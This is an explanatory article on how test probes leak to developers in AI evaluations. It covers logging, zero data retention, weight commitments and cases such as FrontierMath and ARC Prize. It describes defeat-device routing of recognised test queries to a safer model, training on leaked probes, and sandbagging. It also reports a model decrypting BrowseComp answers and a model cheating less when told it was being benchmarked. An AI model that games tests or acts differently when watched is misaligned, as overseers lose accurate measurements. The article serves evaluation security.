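# How Test Probes Leak to the Tested Party in AI Model Evaluation, and How to Prevent It

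## The problem of testing a model that someone else runs

AI model evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Developers test their own models, and government institutes, independent auditors and academic groups test them too. The party that runs the test, called the verifier, usually gives the model a set of inputs and grades its answers. Each input is called a probe, and it can be a question, a request, or a whole task environment such as a simulated computer network. The tested party is the developer or state whose model is being tested.

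The verifier wants to keep its probes secret, because a tested party that knows the questions can prepare the model for them. The tested party wants to keep the model's weights secret, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more of them. These aims conflict because a test has to bring the probes and the weights together on some machine, and whoever controls that machine may be able to see both.

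### The path of one probe

Suppose two rival states have agreed that neither will deploy a model that gives real help with biological weapons. A testing institute in one state has written 300 probes and wants to test a model that runs on a company's servers in the other. One probe is a question about a laboratory procedure, worded like a student's homework question. The institute sends it through the company's API (application programming interface), which lets outside programs send requests to the model. The probe then goes through five stages.

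1. The institute's computer encrypts the probe, which crosses the internet as scrambled data. The company cannot read it yet. It can see which internet address the data comes from, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a dishonest party might recognise a test by its address or its wording, though they add that this may be difficult.

2. A server at the edge of the company's network decrypts the probe, and from here on the operator can read it. Another firm may run that server: OpenAI uses a service of the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its US and European regional addresses. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, an account of the company's cloud system for AI requests, Apple's engineers point out that such a server may end up recording thousands of requests wholesale while technicians are troubleshooting.

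3. The probe moves as plain text into the memory of the machine that runs the model. Software there cuts the text into short pieces, turns the pieces into numbers and feeds them to the model. The operator controls all of this software and can read the probe at any point. So can staff with administrator access, which providers generally use during outages. Apple gives the case of an administrator who backs up data from a live server and copies sensitive requests without meaning to.

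4. A copy goes into the query log, the record of inputs and outputs that the operator of a model can keep. The logs that OpenAI uses to detect abuse may contain prompts, responses and the verdicts of automated classifiers. The company keeps them for up to 30 days by default, and longer where the law requires it. Some of the intermediate numbers that the model computed from a prompt may also stay on the machine, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours.

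5. The answer travels back by the same route. The edge server encrypts it only on the way out, so the operator holds the answer in readable form too, next to the question.

The operator can read the probe at every stage except the first. Promises can limit what the operator does with it afterward. OpenAI promises not to train on API data unless the customer opts in, and some customers can get zero data retention, a promise that the operator will not store inputs and outputs. Even with zero data retention, automated safety systems still evaluate each interaction, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The plain text is on the operator's machines either way, and the promise covers only whether the operator keeps a copy. The institute cannot check from outside whether the operator keeps one. If it is careful, it will count all 300 probes as spent, meaning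 that the tested party has had the chance to read them.

### Why an encrypted connection does not help

TLS (transport layer security), the protocol indicated by the padlock in a web browser, encrypts data between two endpoints so that no one in between can read it. In the example, the tested party is the receiving endpoint, so TLS hides the probe from eavesdroppers but not from the one reader the institute was worried about.

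Messaging services avoid this problem with end-to-end encryption, which lets the company relay messages it cannot decrypt. The company only has to pass each message on, but a model operator has to compute on the request. Running a model on an input, called inference, consists of a very long series of multiplications between numbers that represent the text and numbers that make up the model's weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states that this computation needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights. Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but in June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that these were not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI inference demands.

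An ordinary machine needs the probe and the weights unencrypted, so whoever controls the machine can read both. Running the test on the tested party's servers exposes the probes to that party, and running it on the verifier's servers exposes the weights to the verifier. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes earlier high-stakes outside evaluations as a choice between these two risks.

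### Models that anyone can download

Nobody has to make that choice for open-weight models, because a verifier can download the weights and run its probes on its own computers. Other developers keep the weights private and offer the model only as a service.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares a Chinese open-weight model with several others. The tests included PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI does not publish. CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud APIs, so it had to send the PortBench tasks to machines that other organisations operate. The models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek were easier to test in private because their developers had released the weights. CAISI downloaded those weights and ran the models on its own cloud servers,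 without sending anything to either company's API.

A verifier cannot count on having access to a model's weights. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and that its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, a model released the previous December and available only as a service. The most capable models, which an agreement between states would most need to cover, have private weights. Their owners do not lend those weights to outside evaluators to keep tests secret either. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, knew of no outside evaluator who had received a frontier model's readable weights for that purpose.

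### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) define this conflict formally in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. A model owner $M$ and an evaluator $E$ each know a set of things, $I_M$ and $I_E$, and the two sets may overlap. Each has a private subset, $P_M$ or $P_E$, that it wants to keep from the other. The required sets are $R_E$, which the evaluator needs from the owner for the evaluation, and $R_M$, which the owner needs from the evaluator.

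A privacy problem exists when $P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$, meaning that the evaluator requires something the owner wants to keep private. (The paper's own explanation swaps the two parties here, but the formula is clear.) A privacy problem also exists when $P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$, meaning that the owner requires something the evaluator wants to keep private. If both overlaps exist, the parties have a mutual privacy problem. "Information" here includes facts, procedures, objects such as models and datasets, and assurances, for instance that what the other side handed over is accurate.

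In the example, the company's private set contains the model's weights, design and training method. It may also contain details of the model's safeguards and versions of the model without them. The institute's requirements depend on how ambitious it is. To grade 300 answers, it doesn't need the weights, but it does need to know which version of the model produced the answers and whether users get the same one, since the company could substitute a well-behaved version for the test. The institute would also like a version without safeguards, to see the most the model can do. If it decides to protect its probes by running the model itself, $R_E$ also includes the weights.

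The institute keeps its 300 probes and its grading method private, and this overlaps, less obviously, with what the owner needs to see. Bucknall and colleagues concede that an owner may have no explicit need to see the contents of a test. But the owner does need assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds and keeps good security, and the direct way to get it is to watch what the evaluator does. A suspicious owner has good reason to watch, because some patterns of queries can extract facts about a model's internal dimensions when the service also returns the probabilities behind each answer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the tested party could accept hidden probes if the test revealed very little information, such as a pass or a fail. The verifier could instead show more of its probes, but that would make cheating easier.

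The institute's probe set is private only while the company knows none of the probes in it, so $P_E \cap I_M$ must be empty. Once a probe reaches the company's servers in readable form, the institute can no longer safely assume that it is outside $I_M$. By the end of the run, the institute can't be sure that any of the 300 probes is still private.

Not everyone agrees that probes should be secret from the developer. After an outside group audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues take this objection seriously, but reply that deeper access to the model would give evaluators many of the same benefits, and that independence may be worth rediscovering a few things the developer already knows. They also address the objection that the public should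 be able to scrutinise how evaluators work. They treat this as a matter of degree, since an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators without publishing their tests. The case for collaboration is good when the developer wants the test to succeed, but has little force when the developer would prefer the test to find nothing.

### Why rival states have it worse

A company and an auditor in the same country can sign a contract that forbids the company to log the test probes. If the company logs them anyway, the auditor can sue, and the company's reputation could suffer. This protection is limited because the auditor must first discover the breach, but rival states have much less.

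A foreign institute testing a Chinese developer's model as an ordinary customer today would have to accept the developer's standard terms. Under DeepSeek's *Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), the law of mainland China governs disputes, and lawsuits go to a court with jurisdiction over the company's registered office. The terms cap compensation at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which would be very little for 300 probes. Under DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company stores personal data, including what users type, in China for as long as the user has an account, and may share it with public authorities. A Chinese institute testing an American model would face the same difficulty, since OpenAI also keeps logs longer when the law requires it.

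Two governments would negotiate something better than click-through terms, but no court above them could enforce it. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to a serious violation, including sanctions, export controls, reciprocal non-compliance and, at the far end, cyber or physical attack. All of these assume that the injured side can show what happened, which the verifier cannot do if someone quietly copied a query log.

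Even if a company keeps its word, its own government's intelligence services can demand the probes or break in and take them. The probes may be valuable in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues note that test sets in fields such as cybersecurity can contain dangerous information, and a set of questions about weapons also reveals what the state that wrote them knows and fears. The tested party likewise worries that its model's weights will be stolen. The strictest security levels that Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss, taken from a report by the research organisation RAND, are for systems that must withstand theft by the world's most capable states. In a test between rivals, one of those states may be the party asking for a copy of the weights.

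*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. One of its schemes depends on a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, and no such data centre exists yet.

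### The arrangements to compare

Five arrangements offer a way to run the 300 probes:

- A promise not to log: the verifier uses the tested party's service, and the operator undertakes to store neither probes nor answers.
- A verifier-held copy: the tested party hands over the weights, and the verifier runs the model on machines it controls.
- A secure enclave: probes and weights meet in a protected area of a processor, whose encrypted memory the machine's operator cannot read.
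- Computation on encrypted data: the operator's machine runs the model on a probe without ever decrypting it.
- Single-use probes: the verifier accepts that the tested party may read each probe, and discards it after one run.

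## What the tested party can do with probes it has logged

If the company in the example kept a copy of all 300 probes, it could recognise them while a test is running and give them special treatment. It could also train its model on them before the next test. Over several years, it could work out what the institute looks for and what it overlooks.

### During the test: recognising it and answering differently

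A company could pass a test by having a better-behaved model answer it. To do this, it must tell the institute's requests from everyone else's. The institute's account name or internet address may be enough, but if the institute uses an anonymous account, the company has to go by content. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how an operator could compare each incoming request with a list of known test questions, by exact match or by similarity of meaning, and route the matches to a different model. In their scenario, a dishonest firm gives auditors the advertised model and gives paying customers a cheaper one. A company with a dangerous model to hide could use the same routing to give the institute a more cautious model than its customers get. It can build the list from its query log. Probes logged from a named account in the first round help the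 company spot an anonymous tester who reuses or rewords them in the second.

The company may not need a second model, because it can add a hidden instruction to the request. When Cai and colleagues used hidden instructions to tell three models that they were Meta's LLaMA, asking a model who it was became a much less reliable way to identify it.

Volkswagen did something similar with cars. Its software recognised the US government's emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and weakened the emission controls whenever no test was under way. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer could do this more easily, since it usually knows when a test is happening and keeps control of the model throughout.

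The legal term for such software is a defeat device, and Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, extends it to AI. In Ferrara's definition, some property of the input differs between tests and ordinary use, the system's behaviour secretly depends on that property, and the result is a better score on the test:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{eval}}[\varphi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}[\varphi] \geq \Delta > 0$$

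Here $\varphi$ is the score on the test's stated criterion, and the two terms are its averages over test inputs and over ordinary inputs.

Ferrara's clearest example of a swap based on where requests come from involves Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), a website where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. In April 2025 Meta submitted a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental", which briefly ranked second on the site's leaderboard, but the Llama-4 Maverick it released to the public was a different version. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its submission policy didn't match what it expected, and then tightened the policy. The word "Experimental" gave some warning, so this was less covert than Volkswagen's software, but the score still didn't measure the model the public got.

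The company passes this test without changing the model its customers use. Outside checks can catch some swaps. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to identify models from the text of their answers. Earlier work had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of one series with about 80%. But when Cai and colleagues compared models with compressed copies of themselves, accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. The accuracy of detecting a more cautious variant of the same model could fall anywhere in this range.

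These checks also need trustworthy samples from the genuine model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which tests a detection method on 16 models, begins by recording a reference fingerprint of each. The institute has no such reference for a rival's private model. It could open ordinary customer accounts and compare their answers with those it gets officially. Researchers at West Virginia University similarly exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. Ferrara proposes a more systematic version, in which the tester varies one possible trigger at a time and looks for jumps in behaviour. But if the company recognises probes by their content, repeating them from a second account will produce the same doctored answers. The institute would have to write new probes for the comparison, and these would also reach the company.

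An operator that cannot read the probes cannot match their content. Swapping the model unnoticed is harder if the operator has made a weight commitment, which means handing over a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights before testing. Neither measure stops the model itself from recognising a test, which can happen without the operator reading a log. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers.

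### Before the next test: training on the probes

If the institute plans to reuse its probes, the company can train its model on them first. To do this, it needs the text of the probes, good answers to them and a training run. The institute's grading key would help, but the company can write the answers itself or have a strong model write them. The model then keeps scoring higher, even if the institute comes back under another name from another address.

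In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how scores change with the number of copies of a test in the training text. They trained small language models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into the training text, then counted how many of the problems each model solved. With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

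A finer measure picked up the exposure much earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated the loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the reference solutions. For each number of copies $R$, they fitted a curve of the form

$$L_R(x) = E_R + \frac{k_R}{x^{a_R}}$$

Here $x$ is the amount of computation spent on training, and $k_R$ and $a_R$ determine how quickly the loss falls as $x$ grows. $E_R$ is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computation. For clean training text, the floor was 3.594. A single copy of the test brought the loss of almost all the models below that floor, and with 316 copies the floor itself fell to 0.0347. One exposure can therefore lower a model's loss without visibly raising its score.

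The company could easily include a hundred copies of each probe in its training text. The MATH test comes to about 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), or 280 per problem. A hundred copies of 300 probes of that length, answers included, would come to 8.4 million tokens. The largest model in the experiment trained on nearly 7 billion. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more fresh training text diluted the effect, so a few probes that slip by accident into a huge training run may do little, but a company that trains on probes deliberately can choose when and how often to repeat them.

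The gains in this experiment came entirely from memorisation. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell back to those of the uncontaminated models, practically zero. Choosing each token more randomly also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, against about 2 for models with little contamination. A verifier could use both effects to check whether a model has memorised the probes. But these models were tiny, and without contamination they could solve almost no competition problems. A large model that can already do some mathematics might learn something more general from the same 5,000 examples. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against applying their thresholds to frontier models.

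An experiment with a larger model suggests that similar questions can help too. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how much data from Chatbot Arena helps a developer. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with the same number of training steps, and changed only the share of training data that came from the arena. They compared each version's answers to 500 other arena prompts with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also used MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, to check whether the model had improved more broadly.

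| Share of arena data in training | Comparisons won on arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The arena win rate more than doubled while the general score fell slightly. Rewording wiped out the gains on competition problems, where there is one right answer and a memorised solution is useless once the numbers change. On the arena, however, a model can win by giving the kind of answer that judges like, which it can learn from other prompts of the same sort. A safety test that grades tone, caution or the form of a refusal may be closer to the arena in this respect. If so, retiring old probes would give less protection when the new ones closely resemble them.

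Singh and colleagues also show that a developer serving its own model to the arena through an API can collect every prompt sent to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to ask the arena for a share, limited to 20%. Old prompts are useful because people repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% were submitted again word for word the following month. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, so their complaints of unfair treatment call for some caution, but the training experiment doesn't depend on those complaints.

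### Has a developer mined an evaluator's logs?

The two experiments show how exposure affects a score, but not that any developer has trained on an evaluator's probes from its logs. Singh and colleagues consider it likely that developers use their arena data, but they infer this from the incentives. Earlier work on contamination mostly concerned tests that anyone could download. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, examined 31 models and reported that developers had trained on the training questions of mathematics benchmarks, and in some cases on the test questions.

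There appears to be no publicly documented case of a developer mining its logs of an evaluator's queries, but two cases come close. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a critique of private leaderboards, reports that developers had begun fine-tuning on arena conversations to raise their arena scores, citing Google's Gemma models as an example. The arena had published some of its conversations, so this need not have involved a private log. In the other case, Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and had access to the problems, and that Epoch AI disclosed the funding late. OpenAI got this access through an arrangement with Epoch AI, which set out to check whether OpenAI had trained its o3 model on the problems.

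Isaac and colleagues at Google write that contracts and promises not to log have long kept outside test prompts confidential. That may well be true, but evaluators cannot see what happens to a log, so the lack of known breaches is weak evidence that they are rare. Evaluators plan for breaches anyway. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a set of reasoning puzzles, warns that 120 of its unpublished tasks carry some risk of leakage because they have passed through commercial APIs. Truong, Wang and colleagues report in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that Scale AI goes further and bars from its private leaderboard any model that may have been exposed to its prompts through an API.

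### Why a safety probe loses its value differently

An examiner asks about a few facts to estimate how much of a subject the model knows. If the developer has seen the questions and trained the model on those facts, the score no longer indicates how much the model knows about the rest of the subject.

A safety probe tests for a fault, such as a willingness to help with a weapon when the request is disguised as homework. If the tested party trains the model on the probe, the model may become more careful with all disguised requests, in which case the better score is accurate and the leak has made the model safer. Or the model may learn to refuse only that wording, which leaves the fault in place.

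If the institute only reruns its old probes, it cannot tell whether the company has repaired the fault or just taught the model to pass those probes. For example, a model might give real help on 60 of the institute's 300 probes and, a year later, on only 3 of them. The institute could then write 300 new probes about the same fault, with different disguises and procedures. If the model helps on about 5 of these, the company has probably repaired the fault, but if it helps on 55, the company has only taught it the old questions. A leak therefore forces the institute to write new probes even if the company has acted in good faith.

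A developer normally wants a high score on a knowledge test, but under the agreement in the example, the company wants its model to appear to lack knowledge of biological weapons. It could train the model to refuse the 300 questions or answer them badly without removing the knowledge from the weights. Ferrara distinguishes a test's stated criterion from its intended one to cover such cases. The low score meets the stated criterion for approval, but the test was meant to measure what the model can do.

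A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 hints that a model's good behaviour can depend on whether it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most of peralice's other traps, but it exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task. One would expect this pattern if training had removed cheating mainly where the test is easy to recognise. But peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, and the experiment does not show what caused the difference.

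### Over the years: learning what the verifier looks for

A company that keeps the logs of several rounds can learn from them without training on any of the probes, as long as it knows which requests came from the institute and has someone to study them. After three or four rounds, it could list the recurring topics, the languages, the usual disguises, the typical task length and what the institute never asks about. If all the probes are single questions in English, a model that gives dangerous help only in Chinese or only in long conversations would pass every round.

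The log also helps the company recognise new probes by their style and decide what kind of practice questions to write. Singh and colleagues note that developers can benefit from arena prompts without training on them directly, by adjusting the mix of their other training data or by generating similar examples. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen could not have built such precise detection software without detailed knowledge of the test procedure. They add that knowing how the verifier calculates the score can be enough to game a test. If a developer knows that the verifier will count only how many dangerous requests a filter catches, it can make the filter block nearly everything, including harmless requests.

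Discarding each probe after use does not prevent this, because the company studies the discarded probes. The institute has to become harder to predict. Truong and colleagues review economic models of how people respond to rules they cannot fully see. In one, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, an agent knows which measures count toward its reward but not their weights. If the agent dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the examiner does, hiding the weights can work better than any open scheme, because the agent has to spread its effort across the measures. By the same reasoning, the institute could prepare many more topics and formats than it needs and draw a few at random each round. The company would learn the range over time, but it could not predict the next draw. This approach would cost more and make scores from different rounds harder to compare.

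### The case for letting the tested party see the probes

Tests contain mistakes, and the tested party has a strong motive to find them. During their experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used open-source program for grading mathematics answers gave the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. They worked with the developers to correct the error, and the score rose to 100%. They could do this because both the problems and the grading program were public. In a secret test, an error like this could lower a model's scores for years. A company that sees the probes can also fix the faults they expose in its model, which is presumably what the institute wants.

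Secrecy can hide bias as well as mistakes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the staff of two evaluation companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the experimenters fine-tuned one model on each set. Both then judged the two fine-tuned models on 805 new requests. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers in 50.7% of cases, while Claude preferred it in 39.1%. The gap came from the judges' preferences, without any cheating. If one state grades another's models in secret, the tested state can reasonably ask who the graders are and what they count as dangerous help.

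The public also has an interest in knowing what tests contain. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the commentator Gary Marcus complains that hardly anyone knows what is in the framework the US government uses to decide which frontier models may be released. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) makes a similar point about Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, where readers could not tell what kinds of task were in a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. The paper recommends publishing one example question, which would tell outsiders a good deal while keeping most of the benefit of secrecy.

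Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and scoring rules private but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so, much as the organisers of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, do. This answers many of the critics, but it also tells the tested party some of what it would otherwise have to work out from its logs.

Another reply is to let accredited evaluators see material withheld from the public. Bucknall and colleagues see an early form of this in the EU's AI Act, which allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. They also suggest matching secrecy to the subject, so that a test of weapons knowledge stays closed while less sensitive tests are more open. Accreditation is harder between rival states, which would first have to agree on a body that both trust.

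The verifier can also disclose the probes once the results are final. The tested party could then dispute faulty questions and fix real faults in its model, but it would be too late to prepare for that round. LMArena did something like this after the dispute over Llama-4 Maverick, when it released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons behind the ranking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, however, often keeps its face recognition test data secret even after an evaluation ends.

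In the example, disclosing the probes to the company would do little harm, since the institute already has to assume that the company has read all 300. Publishing them would do more harm, because other developers could train on them and anyone could read the questions about weapons.

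## Testing through the tested party's own service

The cheapest way to run the 300 probes is to send them to the company's API and pay for the answers like any other customer. The institute needs no special hardware and no copy of the weights, and the bill is modest. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, spends at most $10,000 on a run. The main cost is the probes, which the company can read. A careful institute would take four steps, in this order:

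1. Obtain a weight commitment before the company sees any probe. If the company could wait until afterward, it could train on the probes first and then commit to the retrained model.

2. Agree in writing on zero data retention and no training use. The agreement should also settle what happens when the company's safety filters flag a probe, since questions about weapons are likely to set them off.

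3. Send all the probes in one short window. If the test takes an afternoon, the company has little time to study the early probes and change how it treats the late ones. The institute records every answer, along with the settings it used. A short window has drawbacks, since a burst of unusual requests is easier to notice and long tasks may not fit. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the nonprofit explains that it ran its newest benchmark at only one level of reasoning effort because it had little time.

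4. Treat the probes as spent. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, recommend assuming that an operator trains on test data whenever it could be doing so. They apply this to every model from the same operator and its affiliates, and to any model trained on those models' outputs. They were writing about developers who want clean tests, so the case for caution is stronger with a rival.

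### What a weight commitment shows

To make the commitment, the company feeds the weights $W$ and a long random number $r$ into a hash function $H$, which turns a file of any size into a short string:

$$c = H(W, r)$$

With the common function SHA-256, $c$ is 256 bits long. The company gives $c$ to the institute and keeps $W$ and $r$ to itself. Changing a single weight produces a completely different $c$, and there is no publicly known way to find a second set of weights that gives the same $c$. The institute cannot work backward from $c$ to the weights, and without the random number $r$, it cannot check a guess about which known model the company is using. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills one terabyte, so a machine processing one gigabyte per second would need only about 17 minutes to compute $c$.

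The institute cannot check the commitment through the API. An inspector must later take the weights the company is using, recompute the string and compare it with $c$. The inspector must either see the weights or work on a machine that both sides trust. If the strings match, the company has not changed the model since the test. If they differ, the company has changed something, but the inspector can't tell from the strings whether it altered one number or trained on all 300 probes. Developers update their models often, so the agreement would have to specify which changes are allowed and require a new commitment for each.

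A commitment also does not prove that the committed model answered the probes. The company could commit to one model, answer with another (the substitution described earlier), and later show the inspector the committed weights, unchanged. Even an honest service may use more than one model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic screened requests to its Claude Fable 5 model for dangerous subjects as a safety measure. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. The coding app noted the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had written an answer. A perfectly accurate fingerprint of Fable 5's weights would not have shown them which answers came from Opus 4.8.

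The recorded answers can narrow this gap. If an inspector later gets the committed weights onto a trusted machine, it can rerun some of the probes and compare the new answers with the old ones. Randomness and small numerical differences between machines may change the wording, so the inspector would have to compare overall patterns, such as how often the model gives dangerous help. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers could start by giving each model version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about the model. The inspector would still have to trust the company to report the correct identifier. Bucknall and colleagues think cryptography may eventually be able to guarantee that the tested and deployed versions match.

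### What zero data retention covers

OpenAI grants zero data retention only to approved customers. For them, it leaves prompts and answers out of its abuse-monitoring logs and ignores any setting that would store a response. This protection covers ordinary text requests but not uploaded files, batch jobs, hosted agents or OpenAI's own evaluation tool. An institute that uploaded its 300 probes as a single file could leave a stored copy on OpenAI's servers, even with zero data retention switched on.

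OpenAI also makes several exceptions to zero data retention. If a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, the company keeps it for manual review, because it is legally required to report such material. It can also withdraw zero data retention on a given model from a particular customer, after written notice. It may then store the customer's content in encrypted form, which staff do not look at unless the law requires them to. Alternatively, but only to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. An institute that sends disguised questions about biological weapons closely resembles the kind of customer this last exception is meant for.

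Courts and governments can override the 30-day limit on OpenAI's ordinary logs too. A legal hold, which is an order to preserve records for a lawsuit or investigation, would fall under the general exception for legally required retention.

Anthropic has stricter data retention terms for its most capable models. As of November 2026, its *Covered Models* terms state that the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and longer for a safety investigation or a legal requirement. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so Anthropic cannot detect such misuse if it discards each request immediately. Some customers can temporarily get zero data retention on the Fable models for internal business applications, but Anthropic can change or withdraw this offer. The offer excludes the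 Mythos models, which only approved partners can use.

Both companies are moving toward a compromise in which the customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, but the developer's automated systems still analyse the traffic. In OpenAI's version, called Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a suspected problem. This might satisfy a bank, but for the institute even the category is a leak, because OpenAI would learn what the test is about from a run of alerts about biology.

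### Why an outsider cannot check compliance

A server that secretly copies every probe to a second disk can return exactly the same answers as one that doesn't, so the institute cannot detect the copying from outside. Inspectors with access to the company's machines could confirm that a particular log is empty, but not that no copy exists anywhere. Three hundred paragraph-long questions take up only a few hundred kilobytes, and anyone could carry them out on a memory stick.

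Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether developers apply zero data retention to outside evaluations, and whether anyone could verify it if they did. They suggest that cryptography might one day prove that an API operator is not logging, but they knew of no work toward this. They add that evaluators have little bargaining power, since developers take part voluntarily and can refuse terms they dislike.

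The promise is still worth getting. It keeps probes out of routine logs, where an engineer might later innocently add them to training data. It also gives employees something to report if the company breaks it.

### How benchmark owners limit the damage

ARC Prize sorts its unpublished tasks by how widely they have been exposed. It tests commercial services on the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2, which consists of the 120 tasks mentioned earlier as having a risk of leakage. It scores its prize competition on another 120 tasks, which are fully private and accessible to very few people. According to Bucknall and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a semi-private set because of the risk of exposure.

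ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider it tests and turns off web search, because a model that searches the web could send parts of a task to other sites. It still expects some leakage over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

It also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can easily train on the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. But the gap also narrows when scores approach the maximum, as with Claude Opus 5's 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, whether or not anything leaked. On ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder, so a leak of the semi-private tasks would widen the gap instead.

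When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with compulsory 30-day data retention, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests and said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. The next month it tested Claude Opus 5, which is not on Anthropic's list of models with compulsory retention. Jacovi and colleagues recommended this kind of refusal in 2023 as a way to push developers into offering better terms. It works only if the developer wants the score, and a company that expects to fail a weapons test would be glad if the institute refused to run it.

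For open-weight models, a benchmark owner can avoid the developer's servers. *How far behind are open models*, by the team behind the programming benchmark WeirdML, reports that the team, the evaluation group METR and Epoch AI all test Chinese open models on other companies' servers to protect their private questions. Epoch AI does this for FrontierMath. The hosting company can still read the probes, but it has less reason than the developer to care about the score, and the testers look for hosts that offer zero data retention.

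This protection may make the results less accurate. According to the same article, outside hosts sometimes run a model slightly worse than its developer would, because of bugs that are hard to detect. The article estimates that open models are 8–10 months behind closed ones on private benchmarks and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Poor hosting could explain part of the difference, although the team also suspects that developers of open models train toward public tests. A verifier can compare results from several hosts, but this exposes its probes to more companies.

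### FrontierMath and a promise not to train

A contract gave OpenAI its access to FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about.

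Epoch AI staff said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. When OpenAI announced a high FrontierMath score for o3 in December 2024, this promise was the only safeguard, because Epoch AI had not yet finished the holdout set. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had not used the problems to guide o3's development. That may be true, but nobody outside the company could check it. A promise not to train also doesn't stop a developer from running many versions of a model on the problems and keeping the one that scores best.

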